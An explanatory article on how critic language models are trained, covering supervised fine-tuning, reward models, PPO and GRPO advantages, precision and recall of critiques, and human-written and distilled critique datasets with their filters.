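# How language models are trained to write critiques: data, reward signals and training pipelines

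## What a critic model does and how its training is organized

A critic model, or critic, is a language model trained to read a piece of work and write down what is wrong with it. The work can be a computer program, a proof, an essay or a research paper, and it usually comes from another language model, called the generator. The critic's text, called a critique, points out flaws, often suggests fixes, and may end with a score or a verdict, which is an overall judgment such as "correct" or "incorrect". If the generator then uses the critique to write a new version of the work, that version is called a revision. If x is the task, y the generator's answer, c the critique and y′ the revision, the critic turns (x, y) into c, and the generator turns (x, y, c) into y′.

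Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns n separate empty lists, and the generator writes this:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [list()] * n
```

For n = 3, the function returns the same empty list three times, because multiplying a list in Python repeats references to its contents instead of copying them. The result looks like three separate lists, but appending a 5 to any of them makes it appear in all three. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) uses nearly the same bug to illustrate how OpenAI collected data for CriticGPT, its critic for code.

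A good critique of this function would be: "All n entries are the same list, so a change to one changes them all. Create a new list for each entry with `[list() for _ in range(n)]`." A critique that misses the bug might make a fair but unrelated complaint: "The name n_lists is not very descriptive." A critique can also invent a flaw: "The function crashes when n is 0, because Python cannot multiply a list by zero." Multiplying a list by zero in Python actually gives an empty list. Papers often call an invented flaw a hallucinated bug. It wastes a human reader's time, and a generator that acts on it will add unnecessary code.

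Developers want critics for three purposes. The first is to help people who rate the output of language models and overlook flaws in it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue that critics can help because confirming a bug takes less effort than finding it. The second is to guide revision. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, CTRL, that sends its comments back to a model that generates code. The third is to give a verdict, which a program can use to pick the best of several answers, to decide when to stop revising, or to reward another model during training.

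What makes a good critic depends on its purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, treat a checker for use in training and a reviewer for programmers as separate design problems. They accept an over-sensitive checker in training, where it can also use extra information about the task. A reviewer for programmers has to guess what the code's author intended, and people stop using it if too many of its comments are wrong.

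### A correct verdict and useful advice

Training has to teach a critic both to judge whether an answer is correct and to give advice that fixes its errors, and a critic can do one without the other. For the list function, one critic might write: "Incorrect. The function should reject negative values of n." The verdict is right, but a generator that follows the advice adds a check for negative numbers and leaves the shared list in place. Another critic might write: "Correct. For readability you could write `[list() for _ in range(n)]`." The verdict is wrong, but the advice happens to remove the bug. In a system like that of Xie and colleagues, where revision stops once the verdict is "correct", the generator would never use that advice.

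Xie and colleagues call the ability to give verdicts discrimination and the ability to give advice critiquing. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls them discriminability and helpfulness. The two abilities need different rewards. If the correct verdict is known, a program can give the critic a verdict reward for matching it. This takes little work, but where half the answers are wrong, a critic that guesses at random earns the reward half the time. Advice can't be checked this way, since many different comments could lead to the same repair. Either a person or a judge (a language model that scores texts) has to read it, or the builder lets the generator act on it and gives a revision reward if the new version succeeds.

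### Supervised fine-tuning

A critic starts out as a language model that has already learned, from a great deal of text, to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues that training on examples of the output that developers want. For a critic, each example consists of a task, an answer and a critique of the answer, and training minimizes

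L = −Σₜ log π(cₜ | x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

where cₜ is the t-th token of the critique and π is the probability that the model gives it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this is the same loss as in the original training. What changes is the data and the masking: the sum leaves out the tokens of the prompt. Saunders and colleagues masked the text, the question and the answer under criticism in this way, so that their models learned to write the critique and did not learn to reproduce the flawed answer.

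SFT teaches the form of a critique well, but its loss gives a token that names the bug the same weight as a filler token. A model can therefore learn how good critiques sound and write an equally specific, confident critique of a flaw that does not exist. SFT also gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

### Reward models, RLHF and PPO

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques instead of copying examples. Each critique receives a number, called the reward, and training makes critiques with higher rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard form of this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People first write demonstrations, on which developers fine-tune the model. People then compare several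 outputs for the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The same method can train a critic if the outputs are critiques.

The reward model stands in for human raters because reinforcement learning needs scores for far more critiques than people could read. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number r. If it scores critique a at r_a and critique b at r_b, the predicted probability that a person prefers a is

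P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

and training minimizes −log P for the critique that the person did prefer. Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88. If the person chose the critique with the higher score, the loss is 0.13; if the person chose the other, it is 2.13. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score means nothing by itself.

For the last step, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO requires an advantage A for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A separate value network predicts the remaining reward, which serves as the expectation. Reinforcement learning researchers have long called this network a "critic", but it only outputs numbers and is unrelated to models that write critiques.

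PPO then changes the model in limited steps. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the critique. PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token that had a probability of 0.10 gains nothing further once it passes 0.12. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from a reference model, normally the one that SFT produced. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and without some restraint the critic can drift toward text that scores well and that no person would like.

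### GRPO and the group advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value network. That network is typically about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the network has to make a prediction at every one. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the expectation. For a critic, the group consists of several critiques of the same answer. If critique i has reward R_i, its advantage is

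A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the list function, and each earns 1 if the generator's revision passes its tests and 0 if it does not.

| Critique | Revision | R_i | R_i − mean | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries are the same list | Creates separate lists; passes | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
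| The function's name is vague | Renames the function; fails | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| The function crashes at n = 0 | Adds a needless check; fails | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A comprehension would be more readable | Creates separate lists; passes | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, so their average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. (Software that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four gives ±0.87.) Training makes the critiques with +1 more likely and those with −1 less likely. The remark about readability gets the same advantage as the correct diagnosis. The advantage also applies to every token of a critique, so if the critique that found the shared list had contained a false sentence, GRPO would have reinforced that sentence too.

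With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The single success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so a rare success receives a larger update.

If all four rewards are equal, every deviation from the mean is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator so that the result is 0. No critique then becomes more or less likely because of its reward, even if all four were excellent or all four were useless. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general result for rewards of 0 and 1 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that makes the successes more likely and the average direction that makes the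 failures more likely. With k successes among G outputs, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest for an even split and zero when k is 0 or G.

A GRPO group is wasted when all its rewards are equal. If each of the G critiques in a group succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of four, that is 12.5% of groups at p = 0.5 and 81% at p = 0.05. A critic that rarely writes a useful critique therefore learns very little from GRPO, which is a good reason to begin with SFT.

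### Precision, recall, correction and damage

Precision is the share of a critique's points that are true. Recall is the share of the work's real flaws that the critique reports. If a program has four bugs and a critique lists five, of which three are real, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Listing more points tends to raise recall and lower precision.

Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a long piece of work contains. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) use a reference critique in place of the unknown list of flaws. They split it into its smallest units of information and measure recall as the share of those units that the critique under test covers. For precision, they split the critique under test in the same way and measure the share of its units that are factual. Precision in this sense does not measure whether a point was worth making,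 so the complaint about the function's name could get a perfect score. The same two terms also apply to a critic's verdicts on whether works are correct. Precision is then the share of the works a critic calls incorrect that really are incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect works that it catches.

Two further measures describe what happens after revision. The correction rate is how often wrong answers become right, and the damage rate is how often right answers become wrong. Each rate can be given as a share of the initially wrong or initially right answers, or as a share of all answers, and the two versions are easy to confuse. If a generator gets 40 of 100 questions right, then reads the critiques and revises, 15 of the 60 wrong answers might become right and 4 of the 40 right answers might become wrong. The correction rate is then 25% of the wrong answers, or 15% of all answers,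 and the damage rate is 10% of the right answers, or 4% of all answers. Subtracting the damage rate from the correction rate gives the change in accuracy, here from 40% to 51%, only when both are shares of all answers. Xie and colleagues define their rates as shares of the initially wrong and initially right solutions, but their figures for one set of programming problems add up only if they are read as shares of all solutions.

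The starting accuracy also matters. If 90 of 100 answers start out right, a critic that helps fix half the wrong ones gains 5 answers, but it loses slightly more than 5 if it also causes 6% of the right ones to become wrong.

### The order of a training pipeline

Most pipelines go through the same stages, and each stage settles a question on which the next one depends.

| Stage | What the builder does | Question |
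|---|---|---|
| Examples | Gathers pieces of work and critiques of them | What does a good critique of this kind of work look like? |
| Supervised start | Fine-tunes a language model on the critiques | Does the model write usable critiques often enough for reinforcement learning to improve on them? |
| Reward | Chooses human ratings, known verdicts, successful revisions or a judge | What will separate a better critique from a worse one? |
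| Reinforcement learning | Samples new critiques and updates the model with PPO, GRPO or a similar method | Which of the model's own critiques should become more likely? |
| Test | Runs the critic on work that it did not see in training | Does it find real flaws without inventing others, and do revisions improve? |

Developers also skip or repeat stages. Saunders and colleagues use only supervised training. Xi and colleagues run reinforcement learning twice, first with a verdict reward and then with a revision reward added. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the latest model, training a new reward model on them and optimizing again, a cycle that can repeat as long as there is money to pay raters.

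## Collecting critiques written by people

Supervised fine-tuning needs critiques for a model to copy, and the most direct way to get them is to ask people to write them. People can judge which flaws are worth a reader's time, and that judgment is hard to turn into a reward. But they work slowly and miss some flaws, and a model that copies them can learn to miss the same ones. Saunders and colleagues built a large dataset of human critiques at OpenAI in 2022 and also measured how much their labelers missed.

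### Several tasks from one summary

The critiques were about topic-based summaries, which are at most a paragraph long and cover one aspect of a longer passage. Contractors wrote over 6,000 topic questions and summaries for over 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and the web. In one passage, a quiet king turns out to be a character from the video game Minecraft, and the topic question is about the story's setting. The table shows this example in each of the main training tasks.

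| Task | What the model reads | Output in the example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage and question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Flawed or not | Also an answer | Yes | 31,279 |
| Critique | Also an answer | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game | 15,277 |
| Helpful or not | Also an answer and a critique | Yes | 41,724 |
| Revision | Also an answer and a critique | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft | 14,323 |

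The researchers removed the critique from half of the revision examples so that the model also learned to revise without one. They added 19,194 critiques from earlier work on ordinary summaries and question answering.

The two yes-or-no tasks each produce a score, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). The researchers needed these scores because their model writes a critique whenever prompted, even if the summary is perfect. The first score helps decide whether to request a critique, and the second ranks the critiques the model writes.

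### Three rounds of collection

In the first round, labelers wrote only questions and summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. That model wrote the summaries for the second round, in which labelers looked for flaws, wrote critiques and revised the text. For the third round, a newly trained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and labelers marked the helpful ones.

Collecting the data in rounds matters because a critic has to handle the mistakes that language models make, which differ from those a contractor makes when writing a summary by hand. The third round adds the bad examples that imitation lacks, because the helpfulness labels also cover the model's own failed attempts.

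The instructions required each critique to make a single, specific point, so "This answer could be better" was too broad. Labelers listed the most serious flaws first and marked each as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as bad as the one below it. When they also wrote revisions, they wrote one per critique, each building on the last. They rated every summary from 1 to 7 and had to write at least one critique for any rating below 7. To check the labelers' consistency, the researchers gave about 5% of the tasks to ten people each.

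Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all the tasks together, in a single pass over the shuffled examples. They wanted the critic to know everything the summarizer knew, so that ignorance would not explain a missed mistake. They separately measured whether a critic puts what it knows into words, as the gap between detecting flaws and criticizing them. Labelers found the model's critiques helpful more often than those of a general instruction-following model, but much less often than critiques written by people.

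### How much people miss

The main experiment tested whether the critic helps people find flaws. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a labeler working honestly, and one in which the same labeler had hidden a subtle flaw. People critiqued each summary once with help and once without, with a different labeler for each of the six conditions. Those with help saw eight critiques from the model, minus duplicates, with the most promising at the top. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

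Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% of the time with it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is roughly two and a half standard errors, which is decent evidence from a fairly small experiment. To check whether people were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the study had the labelers who hid the flaws judge everyone's critiques. They considered 71% of the critiques written with help valid, compared with 73% of those written without it. The average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

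Most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws, and the task was not very hard, taking people up to about ten minutes. But the 27% is a problem for training on human critiques. The labelers missed the worst flaw in most of the misleading summaries, even though they were instructed to take enough time to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time.

Such missed flaws especially harm the flawed-or-not labels, because Saunders and colleagues counted a summary as sound whenever the labeler wrote no critique of it. In the experiment, unassisted labelers criticized 54% of the model's summaries, and assisted labelers criticized 78%. If labelers were similarly lenient during training data collection, many flawed summaries were labeled as sound.

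### Using the critiques for revision

Saunders and colleagues also had the model revise its own summaries, with and without a critique. Revisions with a critique beat direct revisions only when the researchers sampled N critiques and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score (best-of-N selection). Small models did not improve their summaries either way. The results were noisy, and sampling eight direct revisions and keeping the one scored as least flawed seemed to work better than using critiques.

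So an average critique from a model trained to imitate people helped little more than an instruction to revise without a critique. The improvement came from selecting among the critiques, which relied on the helpfulness labels. A builder with a limited budget therefore has reason to spend part of it on judgments of the model's critiques, rather than all of it on new critiques for the model to imitate.

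### Critiques that people have already written

Forum replies, code-review comments and published peer reviews are critiques that researchers can collect without commissioning them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherd*, trained a small critic partly on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 sections of the forum Reddit. They treated a reply to an answer as a critique of it. Since most replies don't criticize the answer, they looked for phrases such as "disagree" and for cases where the answer's author edited it after the reply. As a rough check on accuracy, they required a reply that called an answer wrong to have more votes than the answer. Some odd examples still passed the filters, including a reply whose writer tells someone "You are obviously wrong" about Internet Explorer and ends with a plea for somebody to kill the browser.

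Code review offers far more data. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) used a language model to classify 176,613 comments that reviewers had left on proposed code changes. About 80% concerned refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), 19% concerned bugs, and only 2% concerned tests. Perhaps reviewers comment more on structure because its problems are easier to spot than bugs, but the code may also have contained few bugs. Either way, a critic that copies these comments will discuss structure about four times as often as bugs.

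A more basic problem is that many review comments are unsuitable as training targets. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre et al., 2026) drew 383 random examples from a widely used set of 117,739. Two researchers judged whether a model that saw only the code change could be expected to write the comment, and whether the comment called for any action. They rejected 184 examples (48%), of which 98 asked for no change (many were just questions), 25 were unclear, and 61 depended on something outside the code shown, such as another file or an earlier conversation. *Code Review Automation* (2024) had earlier put the noise in such data at about 25%.

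The 61 comments that depend on missing context are probably the most harmful, because they train the model to name problems it can't detect from its input. The model can only guess at these problems, so it learns to invent flaws.

Cleaning helps only up to a point. Centellas-Claros and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini to pick out the unsuitable examples, and giving them a detailed list of the kinds of unsuitable comment hardly improved the results. They tested only those two models, and current ones may well do better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues removed 5,895 irrelevant comments (such as "Same here etc :)") and had a model rewrite the rest more clearly. The rewritten comments all sounded alike, so in a second version they kept 92,894 good comments as they were and rewrote only the other 77,824. Rewriting can make a vague comment clear, but it can't point out a bug that the reviewer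 missed. Lin (2024) tries to address that weakness in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* by using each reviewer's past experience as a signal of quality during training.

### Critiques written to order

For the other part of their data, Wang, Yu and colleagues paid a vendor $8 per example for critiques of answers to reasoning questions and of summaries. They showed annotators the correct output next to the flawed one, which makes errors much easier to find. After filtering, 1,317 examples remained. Adding them to the forum data in steps improved the critic, as rated by GPT-4 on 52 test questions. When people rated the critiques, the critic got the highest score more often than ChatGPT did, but it also misjudged more often whether the answer was right.

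Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected feedback on a much larger scale for *HelpSteer3*. Over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries commented on responses from many language models, and the final set covers 81,642 responses. Each comment had to be 2 to 10 sentences long and begin by stating how helpful the response was, on a five-step scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. Annotators could look things up but could not use language models. Science and programming tasks went to people with relevant degrees or experience. Three to five people commented on each response, and the researchers kept the comments from the three whose overall ratings agreed most closely.

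Other annotators then edited 14,461 of the responses using the feedback. Many at first ignored the feedback and changed whatever they liked. The researchers had these edits redone and trained a reward model for editing on pairs of the bad and good versions.

They used these data to train one model to give feedback and another to edit. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the two models together raised the score of a strong 70-billion-parameter model from 85.0 to 87.0. When that model wrote its own feedback and edits instead, it scored 84.6. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so these differences are only suggestive. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, an editor trained without any feedback did better than one trained with it, so simple answers seem to gain little from a critique.

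*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding collection process. A model drafts detailed descriptions of video clips, and annotators critique them. A model then rewrites each description from its critique, and the annotator keeps correcting the critique until the new description is right. The critiques therefore have to be complete and say how to fix each error. The process produced about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and revision.

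Cen and colleagues then damaged their critiques on purpose, trained the same model on each version and used BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, to measure how closely the model's critiques matched human ones.

| Critiques used for training | BLEU of the critic's output |
|---|---|
| Human, checked by a second person | 41.7 |
| Human, before that check | 35.7 |
| Without the suggested fixes | 32.9 |
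| With one correction left out | 28.7 |
| With a false point put in | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.2 |

False points did the most harm. BLEU measures similarity to the reference critiques, which came from the same annotators as the checked data, so the table probably exaggerates that data's advantage. But the trained model's accuracy at picking the better of two descriptions also fell with the false points, from 89.8% to 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

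### Checking instead of writing

Writing critiques is slow, so several recent projects have a model write them and people check them. In *MuseCritic* (2026), two music experts listened to each song and had to agree that the model's critique was accurate. If either objected, the model tried again. This produced 2,199 critiques for supervised fine-tuning. For *Counsel* (2026), Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues collected critiques of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, labeled every flagged error as "spot on", as the right place with a poor explanation, or as something the model should not have flagged. Their labels agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was about 0.78). They accepted about 88% of the best critic's locations but only 65% of its explanations.

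Pisupati and colleagues showed annotators only the runs in which a model had flagged something, because looking for unflagged errors would have meant doing the original job from scratch. Data from this kind of inspection can teach a critic to stop raising false alarms, but they contain almost no information about the errors that every model missed.

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts write short critiques of financial briefs and leave the rewriting to language models.

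### Choices in designing a dataset

Developers first have to decide whose work to critique. A critic for one generator learns most from that generator's own mistakes, which is why Saunders and colleagues collected data in rounds. Wang, Zeng and colleagues wanted a general-purpose critic, so they took responses from models of many sizes. Recall is hard to measure on natural mistakes, however. The misleading summaries were useful in the assistance experiment because their writers knew exactly which flaws they had hidden.

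The dataset also needs examples of work without flaws, so that the critic learns when not to suggest changes. When a caption has no errors, Cen and colleagues use a fixed sentence saying that it is accurate and needs no edits. For some artificial tasks, such as addition, Saunders and colleagues balanced the data so that exactly half of the answers were wrong. Too much praise is also a problem. The feedback model of Wang, Zeng and colleagues often described a response without criticizing it, and ten samples contained only about two useful criticisms, so they generated up to 64 comments per response and ranked them by how often words like "however" and "lack" appeared.

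Critiques that each name one flaw are easier to judge, because a labeler can call a single point helpful or unhelpful. Saunders and colleagues tried having the model write a list of critiques, which might have reduced duplicates, but they went back to single critiques for simplicity. If the critic is meant to guide revisions, the dataset needs complete critiques, and annotators need to know that omitting a flaw counts as an error.

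Severity labels are easier to collect when people write the critiques than to add later. The HelpSteer3 comments don't have them for individual points, so when *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared model critiques with those comments, one method needed a language model to separate the core points from the minor ones. Severity can be hard to judge, though. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) rated critiques of philosophical and political arguments for how central the disputed point was and how well the critique refuted it. For one critique of a voting system, one rater gave 0.50 and 0.67, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost equal (0.34 and 0.32), and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise using only the product.

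Expertise is the largest expense. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) spent $40,000 on feedback for about 6,400 summaries and on human evaluations, and let annotators write however they liked. Cen and colleagues hired only people with experience making videos or similar content. They gave over 600 applicants six exams, accepted the top 3% and paid them for a month of training. They also pay bonuses to annotators whose work contains no errors and to reviewers who find an error, so that both have a reason to look closely. Cooper and colleagues did the rating themselves. At their figure of 5 to 15 minutes per short text, 1,458 ratings would take between 120 and 365 hours.

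Even careful experts disagree. Labelers in the study by Saunders and colleagues agreed only about 75% of the time when comparing critiques. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), three people's critiques of the same post shared little wording. One person may notice the lighting and another the composition, so neither need be wrong, but such differences affect how a builder should combine their comments. Keeping the annotators who agree best, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues do, removes careless ratings but can also remove the one person who spotted a real problem. For creative writing, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) used a language model to merge three annotators' comments and resolve conflicts between them. Cooper and colleagues discuss large disagreements and record a new rating if someone overlooked a point, but they always keep the original rating.

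They also warn that a model trained on the ratings could score well by recognizing who wrote a critique, without judging the argument. The long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a recognizable style, while critiques by language models are more often weak.

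## Copying critique ability from stronger models

Most builders get their training critiques from a stronger model, the teacher, and train a smaller one, the student, to reproduce them, because critiques written by models cost less than those written by people. Researchers call this distillation. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote critiques of 32,100 answers at an average cost of $0.29 each, while the human critiques for Shepherd cost $8 each.

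### The steps of distillation

The builder first collects both flawed and sound answers to criticize. Strong models make too few mistakes on easy tasks, so *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo to write ten solutions to each grade-school math problem. Lan and colleagues collected answers from eleven models and, for most questions, used a reward model to pick one poor, one middling and one good answer.

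The teacher then writes the critiques, which are often shallow if it is simply asked for them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepCritic* that critics of math solutions mostly repeated the solution's reasoning and approved it. They had their teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, critique a solution one step at a time. The teacher then wrote a second critique of each step, either checking the step by another method or looking for faults in the first critique, and merged the two. In the data they kept, the second critique had corrected 565 of the 4,100 verdicts on wrong steps.

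Next, the builder filters out bad critiques and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Training minimizes the usual SFT loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the critique given the task and the answer, but now the teacher writes the critique.

A student trained only on critiques that pass a filter learns to imitate those, rather than the teacher's average critique, which includes its mistakes. Suppose a teacher judges a certain answer correctly in 3 of 10 attempts. If the builder samples until a verdict matches the known truth, the training data contain only the correct verdict. Zheng and colleagues describe this as turning the teacher's success in many attempts into the student's success in one, and note that the student can therefore surpass the teacher. The student still has to generalize, because nobody filters its critiques of new work.

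### Early critics and judges

The first widely used datasets of this kind came from GPT-4. *UltraFeedback* (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 255,864 critiques to make the critic UltraCM. Auto-J, another 13-billion-parameter model, learned from only about 4,400 examples covering 58 kinds of task. Prometheus learned from the Feedback Collection, which contains 100,000 answers, and takes a user-supplied scoring criterion and reference answer as input. Its successor, Prometheus 2, also accepts custom criteria, a feature that *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes as unusual among fine-tuned open judges.

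Lan and colleagues compared these datasets by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. GPT-4 rated the written critiques from 1 to 10. The researchers scored the verdicts on a separate benchmark using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.

| Training data | Answers criticized | Rating of critiques | F1 of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 3.73 | 24.7 |
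| Auto-J | 4,400 | 3.56 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 257,000 | 4.42 | 58.7 |
| Feedback Collection | 100,000 | 2.54 | 49.8 |
| MultiCritique (their own) | 32,100 | 5.71 | 75.2 |

The smallest dataset gave better verdicts than one almost sixty times its size. It also nearly tripled the F1 of the verdicts while making the critiques slightly worse, a decline that a builder who checked only the verdicts would have missed. The comparison probably favors MultiCritique somewhat, because GPT-4 both edited its training critiques and rated the results. It also disadvantages the Feedback Collection, because the researchers had to move that dataset's criteria and reference answers from the model's input to its output.

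### Filtering by the verdict

The simplest filter keeps a critique if its verdict agrees with a known answer. Yang and colleagues applied a strict version to math solutions whose steps people had already labeled right or wrong. They kept a solution only if the teacher's second verdict matched the label on every step, which left about 4,500 critiques. Labeling each step is expensive, though, and most dataset builders know only whether the final answer is right.

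A made-up example shows how much that matters. A teacher writes one critique for each of 1,000 flawed answers, half of them easy to criticize and half hard. On the easy ones, it finds the real flaw 75% of the time and invents one 5% of the time. On the hard ones, it finds the real flaw 5% of the time and invents one 35% of the time. In all other cases, it calls the answer correct. A generator fixes its answer 80% of the time after reading about the real flaw. After reading about an invented one, it still fixes the answer 10% of the time, because it happens to spot the real error itself.

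| Critique | Written | Right verdict | Successful revision too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real flaw | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Invents a flaw | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Calls the answer correct | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 340 |

The verdict filter removes every critique that calls a flawed answer correct, but it doesn't remove any that describe a nonexistent flaw. These make up a third of the 600 critiques that pass the filter, and training on them would teach the student model to make things up. Requiring each critique to lead to a successful revision cuts that share to 6%, but also discards 80 good ones.

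Sampling again after a failure makes the verdict filter worse. With up to eight attempts per answer, about 992 of the 1,000 answers get a critique that passes, up from 60% to 99%, but 47% of those critiques describe an invented flaw. Nearly all the additional passing critiques concern hard answers, where sampling continues until a critique calls the answer incorrect, whatever the reason it gives. A builder could easily mistake the higher survival rate for an improvement.

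### Filtering by revision, by several teachers and by a judge

*Critic-CoT* uses GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher. The teacher checks a math solution step by step and stops at the first error it finds, and the solution is then rewritten from that step on. Zheng and colleagues keep a critique of a wrong answer only if the rewritten solution reaches the right answer, and a critique of a right answer only if it reports no error. The teacher gets up to 16 attempts. On the grade-school problems, this process produced 49,832 critiques of right answers and 13,653 of wrong ones.

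They then checked a sample by hand. Of the wrong-answer critiques that had passed the filter, only 86% on the grade-school problems and 85% on competition problems named the right step and the right reason. Roughly one in seven was therefore bad even though the revision had worked. Each percentage is based on 100 critiques, so it could be off by about 7 points. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a revision can succeed even when the critique is vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. They therefore also require a critique to pass a rubric check for relevance and usefulness. They use the critiques that pass both checks to train the generator, but the same checks would suit a critic's training data.

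An agent's success on a long task is even weaker evidence of whether any one piece of advice was good. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) drops only malformed critiques, on the grounds that success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

Lan and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat as teachers. Each model listed flaws and gave a location, description, suggested fix, criterion and severity for every one. GPT-4 then sorted every entry into one of seven categories, each with a penalty.

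| Problem with the entry | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The passage has no such flaw | 5 |
| Wrong description of the flaw | 4 |
| Wrong suggestion | 4 |
| Wrong criterion | 2 |
| Wrong severity | 1 |
| Suggestion that doesn't help | 1 |

GPT-4 merged the good entries into one critique and corrected or discarded the rest. Unlike a vote, this method can keep a criticism that only one teacher made. The researchers did not let the teachers discuss the answers, because models tended to adopt each other's opinions, including wrong ones.

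Training a student on the merged critiques gave only slightly better ratings than training it on GPT-4's critiques alone (5.17 against 5.07). Revisions of math and code also passed more often (20.9% against 18.4%). These gains are modest given that merging required three more teachers and a sorting step, but those three were weaker than GPT-4, so their critiques may have added little.

Relying on a judge this way is risky if the judge makes mistakes, and there is direct evidence that GPT-4 did. For a later round of reinforcement learning, Lan and colleagues paired critiques with very different total penalties and trained a reward model to prefer the one with the lower penalty. When they used GPT-4's penalties alone, reinforcement learning lowered the critic's rating from 5.71 to 4.84. They then had four small models revise each answer eight times per critique, and kept a pair only if the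 preferred critique also led to better revisions on average. With the remaining 19,700 pairs, the rating rose to 6.07.

| Filter | What it requires | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict agrees with known answer | An answer key | Right verdicts with invented reasons |
| Revision succeeds | A generator and a way to check its work | Bad advice that the generator ignored or worked around |
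| Several teachers | Several capable models and a way to combine them | Errors the teachers share |
| Judge's score | A judge that can assess critiques | Whatever the judge believes wrongly |

### Hints and revealed answers

If the teacher fails on every attempt, the builder can drop the answer or help the teacher. Dropping it leaves out the errors that are hard to find. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) helped the teacher in *Verify Less, Evolve More*. They trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine learning program would improve it, so that not every proposal had to be run. They already had results from real runs, which they sorted into five outcomes, from a large gain to a loss.

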